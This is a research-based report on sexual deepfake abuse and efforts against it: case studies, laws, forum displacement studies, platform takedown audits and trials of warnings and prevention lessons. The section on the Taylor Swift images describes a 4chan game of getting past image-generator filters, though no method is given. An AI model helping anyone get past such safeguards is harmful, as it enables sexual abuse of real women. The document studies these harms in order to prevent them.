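Macintosh (2026), in *Teen charged for bombarding city teacher with disturbing images*, reports that a newly qualified teacher in Winnipeg began receiving sexually explicit messages during her final training placement. Some included AI-generated intimate images of her. On 20 June 2026, police arrested a 17-year-old student and charged him with criminal harassment, mischief and distributing intimate images without consent. They also accuse him of making, circulating and possessing explicit material.

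Whoever sent the messages wanted the teacher to see them, which suggests that H, the value of harm in the earlier model, mattered more than the regard of friends. But the sender could have wanted to frighten her, get revenge for something at school or force a sexual exchange on her. He could also have been acting on a dare, in which case friends were a second audience. The charges do not establish the motive, and a court has yet to decide whether the accused student was responsible. The teacher said the emotional toll had been "so huge", and she was anxious about teaching in the autumn.

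404 Media's *Schools Are Failing to Protect Students From Non-Consensual Deepfakes, Report Shows* quotes a report in which teachers said that they and their colleagues were nearly as likely as students to appear in sexual deepfakes. The audience can be very different from the one in Winnipeg. In September 2026, police in Kochi, India, arrested a college student they accuse of circulating altered images of teachers and female students on Telegram and Instagram. Bhatt (2026), in *College student arrested for morphing pix of teachers, students*, reports that investigators were examining bank transactions for signs that he had made money from sharing them.

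### The game behind the Taylor Swift images

In late January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift drew millions of views on X and other platforms. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, traced them to a 4chan community, according to CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*. Its members were playing a kind of game in which they tried to get past the filters on commercial image generators and produce obscene, sometimes violent pictures of famous women. Bloomberg Law's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) adds that players had held daily competitions for weeks. Swift was not the public figure they targeted most.

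Experts thought the 4chan game gave players prestige and a sense of community, according to Newser's *Fake Taylor Swift Images Traced to 4Chan Challenge* (2024), which summarises a New York Times report. This is an outside interpretation, but it is plausible because a competition makes little sense without an audience.

The game also complicates the prediction that easy tools will reduce praise for skill. A picture that a filter is supposed to block shows that its maker got around the filter, so the filter restores some of the difficulty that AI removed. A stronger filter may give these players a new puzzle, but it would still stop many people who aren't competing. Removing the filter would let all of them make the same images with no effort.

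In 2026, Graphika analyst Cristina López G. reported that users of the same forum had made sexual deepfakes of Olympic athletes, and that such communities were adapting to tighter restrictions on mainstream models.

The game better explains why people made the Swift images than why the images got millions of views. People who reposted them on X may never have heard of the game. Some presumably wanted to look, others to mock her, and others to express disgust.

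X blocked searches for Swift's name for a few days, which must have hidden ordinary posts about her too. Her fans posted many flattering pictures under #ProtectTaylorSwift. That may have made the fakes harder to find, but few targets have enough supporters to do the same. OpenAI said the images had not come from ChatGPT or its service for developers. Microsoft said it had strengthened its safeguards and was still investigating.

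### A fake recording and a workplace grievance

On 17 January 2024, a recording began to circulate in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, appeared to insult Black students and Jewish people. Segelbaum and Griffin (2025) report in *‘Life will never be the same’* that, according to prosecutors, the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, used an AI tool to clone Eiswert's voice and emailed the result to two teachers. About 30 minutes later it was on social media, where one account that shared it had 261,000 followers.

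Darien had a grievance against Eiswert, who had recently told him that the school would not renew his contract, according to Newsday. Police said Darien made the clip in retaliation for an inquiry Eiswert had opened into payments to a coach who was Darien's roommate, The Banner reports. The court never tested that account. Darien's original charges included retaliating against a witness, but in April 2025 he took a deal and entered an Alford plea to a single charge of disrupting school operations. In an Alford plea, a defendant accepts that prosecutors have enough evidence to convict but does not admit guilt. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail.

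In court, Darien said he had never meant to harm anyone and had done "what I thought was right". He added that it was wrong to take out his anger on others "regardless of the lack of leadership". Even while apologising, he was criticising his managers, much like the excuse that Sykes and Matza called condemnation of the condemners. (In November 2026, a federal court sentenced him in a separate child exploitation case, as Segelbaum (2026), in *Ex-Pikesville athletic director at center of AI case sentenced*, reports.)

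The events that followed closely match the theory of networked harassment. An accusation reached a large account, angry people flooded the school with calls, and Eiswert received threats serious enough for police to patrol his home. But many people who shared the clip probably believed it was real and thought they were exposing a racist, so they did not need an excuse for abusing an innocent man. A warning about his suffering would probably not have stopped them, but good evidence that the clip was fake might have.

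Whether people believed the clip mattered much more here than in Frost's case, because an obviously fake recording of a racist remark would have done Eiswert far less damage. Eiswert told detectives on the first day that the clip was fake and that he suspected Darien. Experts later confirmed that it contained AI-generated audio, but police took more than three months to make an arrest.

### How schools responded

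In November 2023, the state's anonymous tip line alerted the Lancaster school to the image that had reached other students, but the school did not call the police. The boys went on making images for another six months. Prosecutors said the failure to report was not a crime, and by March 2026 a bill to require such reports had passed only one chamber of the state legislature. Students protested, and the school's leaders left.

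Other schools did more, though families were not always satisfied. After boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey circulated fakes of classmates in 2023, the district said it had immediately consulted the police and offered group counselling to the year group. The New York Times' *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (2024) reports that, five months later, families said the district had taken little public action and done little to update its policies. One mother accused it of making the incident "vanish into thin air". The college in Kochi went further, reporting the accused student to the police and dismissing him.

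Publicity can help targets by showing other students that the school takes the abuse seriously, but it can also lead more people to look for the images. Group counselling at least reaches the students who laughed at a fake, forwarded it or kept quiet, while a case against the maker does not. Trials of school programmes would need to test whether counselling changes what students do.

In Pikesville, the school system faced a different problem, because the fake looked like evidence against its target. The system immediately removed Eiswert as principal. Teachers feared that someone had hidden recording devices around the building, a reasonable worry if the clip was real. Eiswert later sued, alleging that the school system had refused to correct the record, and the parties settled on undisclosed terms. He now runs another school in the county.

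## What happened when laws passed, sites closed and models were removed

Schools and police deal with one fake at a time. In the spring of 2025, American lawmakers and companies acted against the supply of sexual deepfakes as a whole, all within about a month:

- On 23 April, Civitai, a large site where people share image models, announced new content rules. In May it removed its models of real people.
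- On 28 April, the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images, real or fake, without consent. The Senate had already passed it, and President Trump had indicated that he would sign it.
- On 5 May, MrDeepFakes closed. Its operators announced that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service.
- On 19 May, Trump signed the Act. The criminal ban took effect at once, but platforms had another year before they had to remove images on request, as IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains.

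The supplier may have dropped MrDeepFakes because of the House vote, but nobody has confirmed a link.

### How a synthetic control works

Two Princeton researchers, Cuevas and Ribeiro, used these events to study three other forums. Their paper, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, covers 48 weeks from November 2024 to September 2025. They couldn't simply compare posts before and after the House vote, because a forum may grow for reasons that have nothing to do with a law. Instead they built a synthetic control, an estimate of how many posts a deepfake section would have received if nothing had happened. The method has five steps:

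1. Choose the section that the event should affect, and a pool of other sections on the same forum that it should leave alone. Here the pool was other kinds of pornography.
2. Find a weighted average of the pool that closely follows the deepfake section's weekly posts before the event.
3. Keep the same weights and calculate the average for each week after the event.
4. Subtract that average from the real number of posts. The gap is the estimated effect.
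5. Repeat the exercise for each section in the pool, pretending that the event was aimed at it. If ordinary sections show gaps that are just as striking, the result could easily be chance.

An invented forum shows the arithmetic. It has two ordinary sections, X and Y, and the best weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

| | X | Y | Synthetic control | Deepfake section | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, week 1 | 100 | 200 | 125 | 130 | 5 |
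| Before, week 2 | 120 | 200 | 140 | 135 | −5 |
| After | 120 | 240 | 150 | 210 | 60 |

To judge whether a gap of 60 is unusual, researchers average the squared gaps before and after the event. The average is 25 before and 3,600 after, a ratio of 144. Researchers rank this ratio against the ratios for the other sections. If the deepfake section ranks first out of 27, the p-value is 1 ÷ 27, or 0.037. With only ten sections to rank, the p-value cannot fall below 0.1, however large the effect.

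### What rose on the three forums

Cuevas and Ribeiro withheld the names of two forums. Website A has 2.7 million registered users and a deepfake section restricted to adults with some public profile. Users of Website B tag their own posts. The researchers also counted all posts on the 4chan adult board that Cui and colleagues later studied. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% were requests for a sexual deepfake.

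| Section | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfake posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, posts tagged "AI-generated" | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, newly active contributors using that tag | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, posts tagged "Fakes" | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, posts tagged "Celebrities" | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
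| 4chan, posts on the request board | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The changes are large on two of the forums. The weekly gap is roughly half the average number of weekly posts in Website A's deepfake section and about a third of the average on the 4chan board. On Website B, it is just over a tenth of the posts with the AI tag.

The results for Website B are the least convincing. Its AI tag covers anything made with AI, which can include pictures of invented people. The "Fakes" tag, for pictures altered to look like somebody else, is a closer match for sexual deepfakes, but posts with that tag barely differed from the synthetic control. The site had also introduced the AI tag only recently, so some of its growth may come from users learning to apply it. Cuevas and Ribeiro warn that users may have avoided the "Fakes" and "Celebrities" labels, in which case part of the increase is material that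 would previously have been posted under those labels.

### Did people move, or was sharing growing anyway?

Cuevas and Ribeiro conclude that pressure on one part of the trade mainly moved activity elsewhere. They have good evidence that activity didn't fall on these three forums, but much weaker evidence that it came from somewhere else.

MrDeepFakes was too small to account for the increase. By late 2023 it had 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors, or about 160 posts a week since it opened. Even four times that rate would not account for the increase on Website A alone. Website A also gained about 2,560 more newly active contributors than expected over the 23 weeks after the House vote (111.2 × 23), which exceeds the total MrDeepFakes had attracted in nearly six years. The 2,560 figure counts people twice if they return after two months without posting. Some people who had only watched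 videos on MrDeepFakes may also have started posting elsewhere, in which case the closure created new contributors as well as moving existing ones.

The targets don't match well either. MrDeepFakes banned requests for fakes of people who weren't famous, while most requests in the 4chan sample seemed to be for fakes of private individuals, such as wives, girlfriends, coworkers and classmates. So most people who wanted a fake of a classmate had little reason to use MrDeepFakes.

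The deepfake section of Website A began to rise above its synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. MrDeepFakes was still open then, so its closure can't explain the increase. When Cuevas and Ribeiro moved the start of the event back to 16 March, a deadline for sites to assess their risks under Britain's Online Safety Act, the average gap stayed about the same (763 posts), but the ratio of squared gaps rose from 79 to 635. The break therefore fits March far better than April. Cuevas and Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the laws and moved early. Website A would be a sensible choice for such users, since it appears to ignore removal requests.

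Better AI tools, rather than displacement from MrDeepFakes, could explain the growth in deepfake posts. The synthetic control doesn't adjust for better tools because its comparison sections mostly contain ordinary pornography. A new video model that makes fakes more convincing would increase posts in the deepfake section but not in the others, just as displacement would. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could track people who used the same name on MrDeepFakes and another forum, or check whether AI sections with only invented people grew just as fast.

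The Act may also have reduced posting in the comparison sections. It bans real intimate images as well as fakes, and several of Website A's other sections share material from paid subscription sites, some of it probably without permission. If the vote deterred those users from posting, the synthetic control would fall, and the gap between it and deepfake posting would widen even if deepfake posting had not increased.

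The House vote and the closure came seven days apart, so the study can't separate their effects. All of 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, and some early posts after it returned may have been requests that people had saved up. But such a backlog can't easily explain a gap that averages 3,294 posts a week over five months.

Platforms had no removal duties during the study, and prosecutors did not win what they believe was the first conviction until 2026. Cuevas and Ribeiro write that the Act's passage increased posting on 4chan, which is a stronger claim than their design supports. But none of the three forums shows a sustained fall in posting, which is evidence against the hope that passing a law would be enough to deter people. The study provides little evidence about what would happen if police regularly arrested people who post.

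Earlier closures had mixed results. Cuevas and Ribeiro cite research by Zeng, Danaher and Smith on two large sex-advertising sites that closed in 2018 after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, advertisements and visits increased on offshore sites beyond the reach of American courts. Other studies found that banning communities reduced activity on the platform that imposed the ban. MrDeepFakes began as a refuge for the first deepfake community after Reddit banned it.

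Post counts also don't measure what the closed site's members lost. Verified creators lost their badges, reviews and regular buyers. Makers who wanted recognition had to start again, while people who only wanted to swap pictures could do so on Website A the same evening. The closure may have hurt makers who cared about status and money even if the total number of fakes kept rising.

### Models that survived deletion

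Civitai acted at an earlier stage by removing add-on models of particular people. Hawkins and colleagues had counted almost 35,000 models of identifiable people, most of them hosted on the site. They found that enforcement was lacking, although Civitai's terms already appeared to prohibit sexual material of real people. Financial pressure, as well as the law, probably influenced the change of policy. Civitai paused card payments on 23 May 2025 and, according to Cuevas and Ribeiro, turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream payment firms withdrew.

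Talk about models, guides and other resources rose briefly in July and August 2025 on the 4chan thread that Medeiros and colleagues studied. The researchers suggest that users displaced from Civitai may have caused the rise. Their data begin on 9 June, after the removals, so the researchers can't compare the summer with the months before. The short spike could mean that users soon found replacements, or that they gave up looking.

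One comment from July suggests that both happened. The user complained that since Civitai had banned models of celebrities, members had been making new ones privately, but the user could not find models of two particular female celebrities. The removals had left this user without models they wanted, but had also given people who could train models a new way to be useful to the group.

Cui and colleagues found stronger evidence that deleted models survive. Users of the adult board had shared working links to 1,451 sexual models, about 60% of which were add-on models of a specific person. Almost all the links led to one archive that keeps copies of models deleted elsewhere. About 900 of the models shared from this archive (63%) had disappeared from their original host at least once.

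The 63% figure is not the share of deleted models that survive, because Cui and colleagues counted only links that still worked. A model that vanished completely could not appear in their data. Deleted models would also be common in an archive of deleted models, whatever share of them survived overall. To measure how well deletion works, researchers would need a list of everything Civitai removed and would have to search for each item.

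Cui and colleagues also found that nearly all the models in the archive (99.6%) first appeared on Civitai or Hugging Face, another large model-sharing site. If those two companies had refused the models at upload, the archive would have had little to copy, unless the makers had published them somewhere else. The researchers likewise conclude that hosts should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication.

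Removing models of named people mainly protects celebrities. The open-weight image model most often used as the base for add-ons produced 36% of the fully generated celebrity images on the board, but only 18% of those showing other people. To depict a classmate or colleague, a user needs one photograph and a general undressing or video model. These general models aren't named after anyone, so a rule against depicting real people would be hard to apply to them.

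Companies can also remove the reward for spreading a tool. Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 posts and comments on Reddit that mentioned nudify tools. Two thirds included a referral link, usually because the tool gave credits for bringing in customers. In October 2025, the operator of the most-mentioned tool changed its terms so that it could end rewards and cancel credits at will. Mentions fell sharply, and many of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. Some users moved to other tools. The people posting links evidently cared about the rewards, but the drop in mentions doesn't show that anyone made fewer fakes.

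### Reports that X acted on and reports it ignored

A target who finds a fake on a mainstream platform can ask the platform to remove it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested how well this worked on X before any US federal law required removal. They generated 50 realistic nude images of people who don't exist and posted them from ten accounts. Posing as the people depicted, they reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement.

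| | Copyright reports | Nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Images removed within three weeks | 25, all within 25 hours | 0 |
| Accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

The difference is very unlikely to be luck. Even if X's moderators had judged whole accounts instead of single images, the chance of all five suspensions falling in the copyright group by luck would be 1 in 252.

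Both groups of images represented the same kind of abuse, but the platform's legal position differed. US copyright law requires a platform to remove material promptly after a valid complaint, while in 2024 no federal law required the same for intimate images. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Qiwei Li, who led the study, as saying, "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." Copyright complaints may also be easier to process. X allows consensual nudity, so a moderator handling an abuse report has to decide whether the person agreed, which the picture alone can't show.

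Copyright is a poor route for most targets. It belongs to whoever took the photograph, so a woman may have a claim if someone altered her selfie, but not if they used a picture a friend took. She also has to give her full name and address in the complaint.

Fast removal matters because most people see a post soon after it goes up. Li and colleagues note that attention to online content peaks within about 30 hours. A copyright complaint filed immediately would have removed some of these images just before that point, but by then someone who posts for approval has usually received most of it.

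### Since platforms' removal duties began

The Act's removal duties took effect on 19 May 2026. According to the National Law Review, a platform that receives a valid request must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known copies. The duties cover sites and apps that mainly host material from users, and those that regularly publish intimate images without consent.

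Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reports a check of 16 platforms in the week before the deadline. All but Apple's App Store had some way to report a sexual deepfake. Some forms were hard to find. Bluesky offered no route for people without an account, and a separate review found that advertisements for paid removal services could push the official forms down the search results. Having a form also doesn't ensure that a platform acts on reports. X already had one when it ignored all 25 abuse reports in a 2024 audit, so repeating that audit would be the obvious test of the new law.

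The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces these duties, can seek up to $53,088 for each violation. The FTC (2026) opened a website where people can complain about platforms that ignore them. It also sent warning letters to 12 companies that run nudify tools, because they appeared to have no process for removing images. The FTC says the letters urged them to comply immediately. A company might be able to comply by adding a removal form while still selling fakes. By September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained what to do if a platform had not responded within 48 hours. The agency does not appear to have taken a platform to court yet.

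Minnesota went further and passed a ban on nudification technology itself. xAI sued in July to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudify tools and Grok's sexualised images but thinks the ban is clearly unconstitutional because it is so broad.

Criminal enforcement has produced more visible results. James Strahler, an Ohio man, harassed former partners and others with calls, messages and online posts that included real and AI-generated images. The Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* describes him as probably the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. He was sentenced to 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. But he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing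 obscene images of child sexual abuse, so prosecutors could have pursued him without the new law, and the law may account for little of his sentence. Experts told Michigan Public that such prosecutions are getting harder (*Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI*, 2026).

In June 2026, federal agents seized the web addresses of two sites that had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of famous women, after Italian police alerted them to the sites, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. National Law Review's *Deepfake Site Taken Down by DOJ + DHS* (2026) notes that visitors could browse by tags such as "rape" and "degradation", which suggests that some users came partly to see these women humiliated. Nobody has published a study of where those users went after the seizure.

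There are no good figures for how many images platforms have taken down under the removal duties either. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* calls on companies to publish them, partly to reveal abuse of the system. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, told Indicator that short deadlines, large fines and legal protection for mistaken removals all encourage platforms to "remove it, remove it, remove it". She fears that people will file false complaints against sex workers and trans people, and expects platforms close to the administration, particularly X, to get lenient treatment.

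The Act also leaves most of the work to the target. She has to find each image, report it and keep checking for new copies. Someone who wants to torment her can generate a slightly different fake every day, and Techdirt points out that she may be unable to keep up. A platform can automatically recognise identical files, but that won't catch a newly generated picture of the same woman.

### How offences treat motive

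Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, publishing a sexual deepfake of an adult is a crime if the person did not consent, the image isn't a matter of public concern, and the publisher either intended harm or caused it, according to a report on the seizures by Hackread, a cybersecurity news site. Because causing harm is enough, prosecutors can still convict a man who persuades a jury that he only wanted to make his friends laugh, if they can show that the woman suffered.

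The basic sharing offence in England and Wales doesn't depend on harm or on a wish to cause it. The following invented cases, in which all the targets are adults, show the difference.

| What someone does | TAKE IT DOWN Act | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a fake of a colleague and keeps it | Not an offence | Making |
| Asks a forum for one and gets no answer | Not an offence | Requesting |
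| Sends one to three friends for a laugh, and she never finds out | Hard to prosecute without intended or actual harm | Basic sharing offence |
| Posts one as a joke, and she sees it and is distressed | An offence if prosecutors can prove the harm | Basic sharing offence |
| Posts one to humiliate a former partner | An offence | Graver sharing offence |

State laws may cover some of the American gaps, but the federal Act fits people who share fakes to harass much better than those who share them as a joke. Yet fun was the reason sharers gave most often in the three-country survey. Medeiros and colleagues point out that the Act also misses people who request fakes, teach others to make them or promote nudify tools.

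A law based on consent also removes the excuse that it was only a joke. In England, a teacher can simply tell a boy that a joke can be a crime. Under the American rule, whether it is a crime depends on what happens to the girl, which he can't know in advance and may prefer not to think about.

The main objection to consent-based offences is that they criminalise many people who meant no harm, including teenagers. Grading the offences partly answers this, since a court in England can treat a careless joke less severely than a campaign against a former partner. Prosecutors also decide which cases are worth bringing. But whatever the sentence, a conviction for a sexual image can affect a young person for years. Some schools and families might also hesitate to report a boy if they thought the police would charge him.

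The two countries also regulate platforms differently. The American Act gives a target the right to demand the removal of a particular image, while Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal material. The British approach depends less on targets finding the images themselves, but it can be slow, as Ofcom's unfinished investigation of X over Grok shows.

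### What forum users make of the law

An offence can deter only people who know about it and think they might be caught. Medeiros and colleagues found users on the 4chan thread who kept track of the law but had little fear of it. In October 2025, one asked whether anybody had been arrested under the new American Act. Another replied that nobody had, and that people were still posting celebrity fakes every day. A third had claimed in August that celebrity fakes were still legal in the United Kingdom, but sharing them had been an offence in England and Wales for more than a year and a half.

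Some users did change their behaviour. Long-standing members wrote 8% of the comments but about a third of those mentioning a particular encrypted messaging app. Some said they kept their more extreme fakes for private groups there, and one thought that sharing in such groups "isn't technically covered in the law". The law in England does cover it, because the sharing offence applies to any means of showing an image to another person.

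This kind of displacement both helps and harms the target. Fewer strangers see the fake, and it is less likely to appear when an employer searches for her name. But she is also less likely to discover it, and until she does, she can't ask a platform to remove it. The men in the group still get each other's approval, perhaps more of it, because everyone there has chosen to take the risk.

International comparisons can't yet show whether criminal laws reduce sharing. Umbach and colleagues found that people in countries with specific laws still reported making and sharing deepfakes, and concluded that such laws were an inadequate deterrent. But a single survey can't show how many more people would have done so without a law. Belgium had no specific protection when they ran the survey in 2023, yet it had the lowest rate of the ten countries. England and Wales may offer a better test because they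 criminalised sharing two years before they criminalised making and requesting. Repeated surveys with the same questions could show whether each behaviour fell after its law took effect.

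## Experiments on warnings, social norms and prevention

Even with repeated surveys, it would be difficult to separate the effect of a law from other changes at the time. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to see a warning or not, so the two groups differ only by the warning and by chance. Experiments on sexual deepfakes have mostly measured beliefs, judgements and intentions. The best evidence about what people do comes from studies of warnings about real images and about child sexual abuse material.

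### A warning to men offered pornography for a picture

In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) built a fake fitness website to observe young men who didn't know they were in a study. From August 2019 to March 2020, the site carried an advertisement offering free pornography to anyone who uploaded his own sexual picture of a woman. The advertisement asked for a "real pic", so the trial concerned real images. Most visitors came through social media advertising aimed at Australian men aged 18 to 22, and the researchers think the participants were mainly men between 18 and 32.

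Of roughly 28,900 visitors, 528 clicked on the advertisement. Software randomly assigned each of them to one of three groups. The first group went straight to the entrance page of a fake pornography site. The second had to get past a full-screen warning, endorsed by Australia's eSafety Commissioner, that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. The third saw the same words with a nine-second animation in which police arrest a man who has uploaded an image. Anyone who clicked "enter" on the entrance page got a message about routine maintenance.

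| Group | People | Continued past the warning | Clicked "enter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 102 | – | 61 (60%) |
| Text warning | 177 | 98 (55%) | 76 (43%) |
| Text and animation | 249 | 117 (47%) | 94 (38%) |

Across the two warned groups, 40% clicked "enter". The warnings stopped about one attempt for every five men who saw them. Compared with no warning, the text warning about doubled the odds of giving up, and the animation multiplied them by about two and a half. The difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance.

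Some of the men may only have wanted to see the pornography, so clicking "enter" does not show that they intended to upload a picture. Prichard and colleagues accept this, but argue that the warning still kept those men away from a place where they might have decided to share. The interruption itself may also account for some of the effect, because the warned groups had an extra screen on which to change their minds and no group saw a neutral screen.

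Of the men who continued past the warning, 79% went on to click "enter", compared with 64% of the unwarned men who reached the same page. This is what we would expect if a small obstacle mainly deters people with weak motives.

An earlier trial by the same team, *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (2022), tested four warnings on 419 people who had clicked on an advertisement for "barely legal" pornography, a lawful stand-in for child abuse material. Between 38% and 52% of people gave up after seeing a warning, depending on the message, compared with 27% of those who saw none. The most effective warnings said that police could trace people's internet addresses or that the material might be illegal. Messages about harm to viewers or victims were less effective, although only 65 people saw the one about victims, and those victims were strangers. Someone about to forward a fake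 of a classmate might take her suffering more seriously.

In terms of the earlier model, the fake website offered pornography as payment (P), and the warning raised the sanction the men expected (S). The trial therefore applies most directly to people who share pictures to get others in return, like members of Telegram groups that demand contributions. Someone who shares as a joke might respond similarly because he loses little by stopping, but a man who wants to ruin a former partner has more reason to click past the warning.

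The wording would have to change for sexual deepfakes. A man with a fake of an adult colleague could decide that a warning about people who look under 18 doesn't apply to him. Prichard and colleagues expect that a warning about image-based abuse would work better on people sharing pictures of adults. The warning would also need to cover fakes explicitly, since some forum users wrongly believe that fakes are legal.

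### Warnings and chatbots for people who search

Much larger evaluations of warnings cover people who search for child sexual abuse material. They show how warnings perform outside a trial, but they don't measure sharing, and these people may have very different motives from those who share sexual deepfakes.

*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examined warnings on Pornhub in the United Kingdom. From February 2021 the site displayed a warning when a search suggested an interest in child abuse material, and in March 2022 it added a chatbot that directed users to an anonymous helpline. Of about 2.2 million sessions that triggered a warning over a year, almost 82% triggered only one. The evaluators think this may mean people stopped after seeing it. But they had no data from before the warnings began and no comparison group that searched without seeing one,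 so they couldn't tell how many people would have searched only once anyway.

A four-week period in July 2023, when the chatbot was off, provides a better test of what it added.

| Month | What users saw | Searches that triggered a warning, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 101 |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 80 |
| July 2023 | Warning only | 88 |

The rise in 2023 suggests that the chatbot had discouraged some searches, but the warning text had changed twice in the two months before. After the chatbot came back, the rate was not clearly different from the rate in the original warning-only period, though the evaluators had less than a month of data for the comparison.

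Few people asked for help. The site displayed the chatbot about 2.8 million times, which led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the helpline's website and about 68 calls or chats. Some of the typed conversations also went badly. The chatbot gave scripted answers, and the evaluators thought a more responsive one would do better.

Google changed its warning in February 2025. The old version mainly told people how to report illegal material, while the new one emphasized the consequences of searching for it more and linked to confidential therapy. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compares nine countries that got the new warning with five where Google showed none. It subtracts the change in repeat searches in one group of countries from the change in the other, which removes any trend that both groups share.

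The proportion of sessions with another such search fell by 3.8 percentage points more than expected, and by 5.6 points in the Europe-only analysis. These figures compare the new warning with the old one, so the effect of having any warning could be larger. Users clicked a link to a help service in 0.73% of sessions. In the United Kingdom, where the old warning already had such a link, the click rate rose from 0.5% to 1.7%.

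The study used over a million sessions, but Google did not assign countries at random. Press coverage of an arrest in Denmark, one of the comparison countries, seems to have distorted one week of the data. Each log also covers only one Google session, so a person who switched to another search engine would look like someone who had given up.

Safe Online (2026), which funds work on child protection, points out that these messages usually assume a sexual interest in children and may not deter the many viewers who have other motives. Similar warnings about sexual deepfakes would have the same problem. An offer of confidential therapy could help a man worried about his compulsive use of fakes, but a boy who thinks he is playing a joke doesn't believe he needs help.

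Warnings during a search could reach people before they make or share anything. In *Think Twice Before You Search*, Rao and Thakur examine messages for people who look for non-consensual intimate images, real or synthetic, and describe such searches as under-studied. Many people who view sexual deepfakes are merely curious and not strongly committed to continuing. Scanlan and colleagues report that Pornhub's owner already uses deterrence messages for some searches that suggest an interest in non-consensual images, but their evaluation covered only child abuse searches.

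The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Project Intercept Impact Report* (2026) says that warnings now appear on "emerging AI platforms" as well as search engines, and describes them as low-cost and high-impact. The report is partly promotional, because the charity runs the helpline that Pornhub's warning advertises and was using the report to recruit more companies. An image tool is still a sensible place for a warning, because the warning would reach people before they had made anything to share.

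### A ten-minute lesson about deepfakes

In *Deepfake/Real Harms*, Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2026) tested a short online lesson specifically about sexual deepfakes. Participants read three scenarios meant to make them feel empathy for targets and question common myths. In one passage of University College Cork's *Deepfakes/Real Harms Toolkit*, readers learn that celebrities often feel that people who make fakes of them think they deserve it because they are famous. Readers are then asked whether deepfakes can damage and upset public figures.

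The lesson addresses six myths, according to University College Cork's *World-first tool reduces harmful engagement with AI-generated explicit images* (2026), including that a fake does harm only if viewers believe it and that public figures are legitimate targets. These two myths closely resemble excuses that Sykes and Matza identified, denial of injury and denial of the victim. The lesson therefore comes close to testing the prediction that discrediting an excuse in advance will reduce abuse.

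In three experiments with a total of 1,628 people, the lesson reduced belief in the myths and partly reduced intentions to watch, share or make sexual deepfakes. The effect on the intention to watch persisted at follow-up, between one week and one month later. The researchers do not report a similarly lasting effect on the intention to share.

Stated intentions are an imperfect guide to behaviour, partly because participants who have just spent ten minutes reading about targets' suffering can guess which answers the researchers want. Asking again a few weeks later reduces this problem, but participants may still remember what the lesson was about.

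Measuring behaviour directly would take a much larger trial. Suppose researchers split 1,628 adults into two equal groups and followed them until 3.2% of the untreated group, or about 26 people, had made, shared or threatened to share a fake. That is the rate found in the three-country survey. If the lesson prevented a third of cases, the other group would have about 17, and a difference of nine could easily be due to chance. An effect on behaviour would be easier to detect in groups with higher rates of perpetration, which Twomey and colleagues did include.

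The lesson seems best suited to people who are joking, curious or repeating an excuse they have never thought through. One participant quoted in University College Cork's *Our Intervention* said it showed how "even jokes or private videos can hurt others". It is less useful for harassers, because they want to cause harm.

Those who most need the lesson are also unlikely to look for it. In *Designing Responsibly To Stop Deepfake Abuse Perpetration*, Twomey calls this a separate concern and suggests copying search engines, which already direct people who look for child abuse material to support services. A warning could interrupt someone as he searches, and a link to the lesson would give him a reason to reconsider other than fear of the police.

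### Schools and bystanders

Prevention campaigns for teenagers have largely concerned real nudes. The UK campaign described in the Internet Watch Foundation's *Think Before You Share evaluation report* (2025) aimed to help teenagers resist pressure to share pictures of themselves or others. In *Internet Matters x Nominet research* (Reeves, 2023), panels of young people judged the strengths of messages from existing campaigns. Their opinions can help a campaign avoid sounding patronising, but a message that teenagers rate highly won't necessarily change what they do.

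Part of this advice does not apply to sexual deepfakes, because refusing to send a nude does not protect against them. Lessons about fakes therefore have to focus on the people who make, request, forward and laugh at them. University College Cork has tested its lesson on adults and university students, and says it plans a trial in secondary schools.

Bystander training teaches people who witness abuse to object, support the target or get help. It could work better than a warning on people who share abuse as a joke, because it tries to change the reaction they hope to get. University College Cork says its toolkit can also encourage people to speak up when friends promote harmful deepfakes. However, Twomey and colleagues report effects only on participants' own beliefs and intentions, not on whether anyone later challenged a friend.

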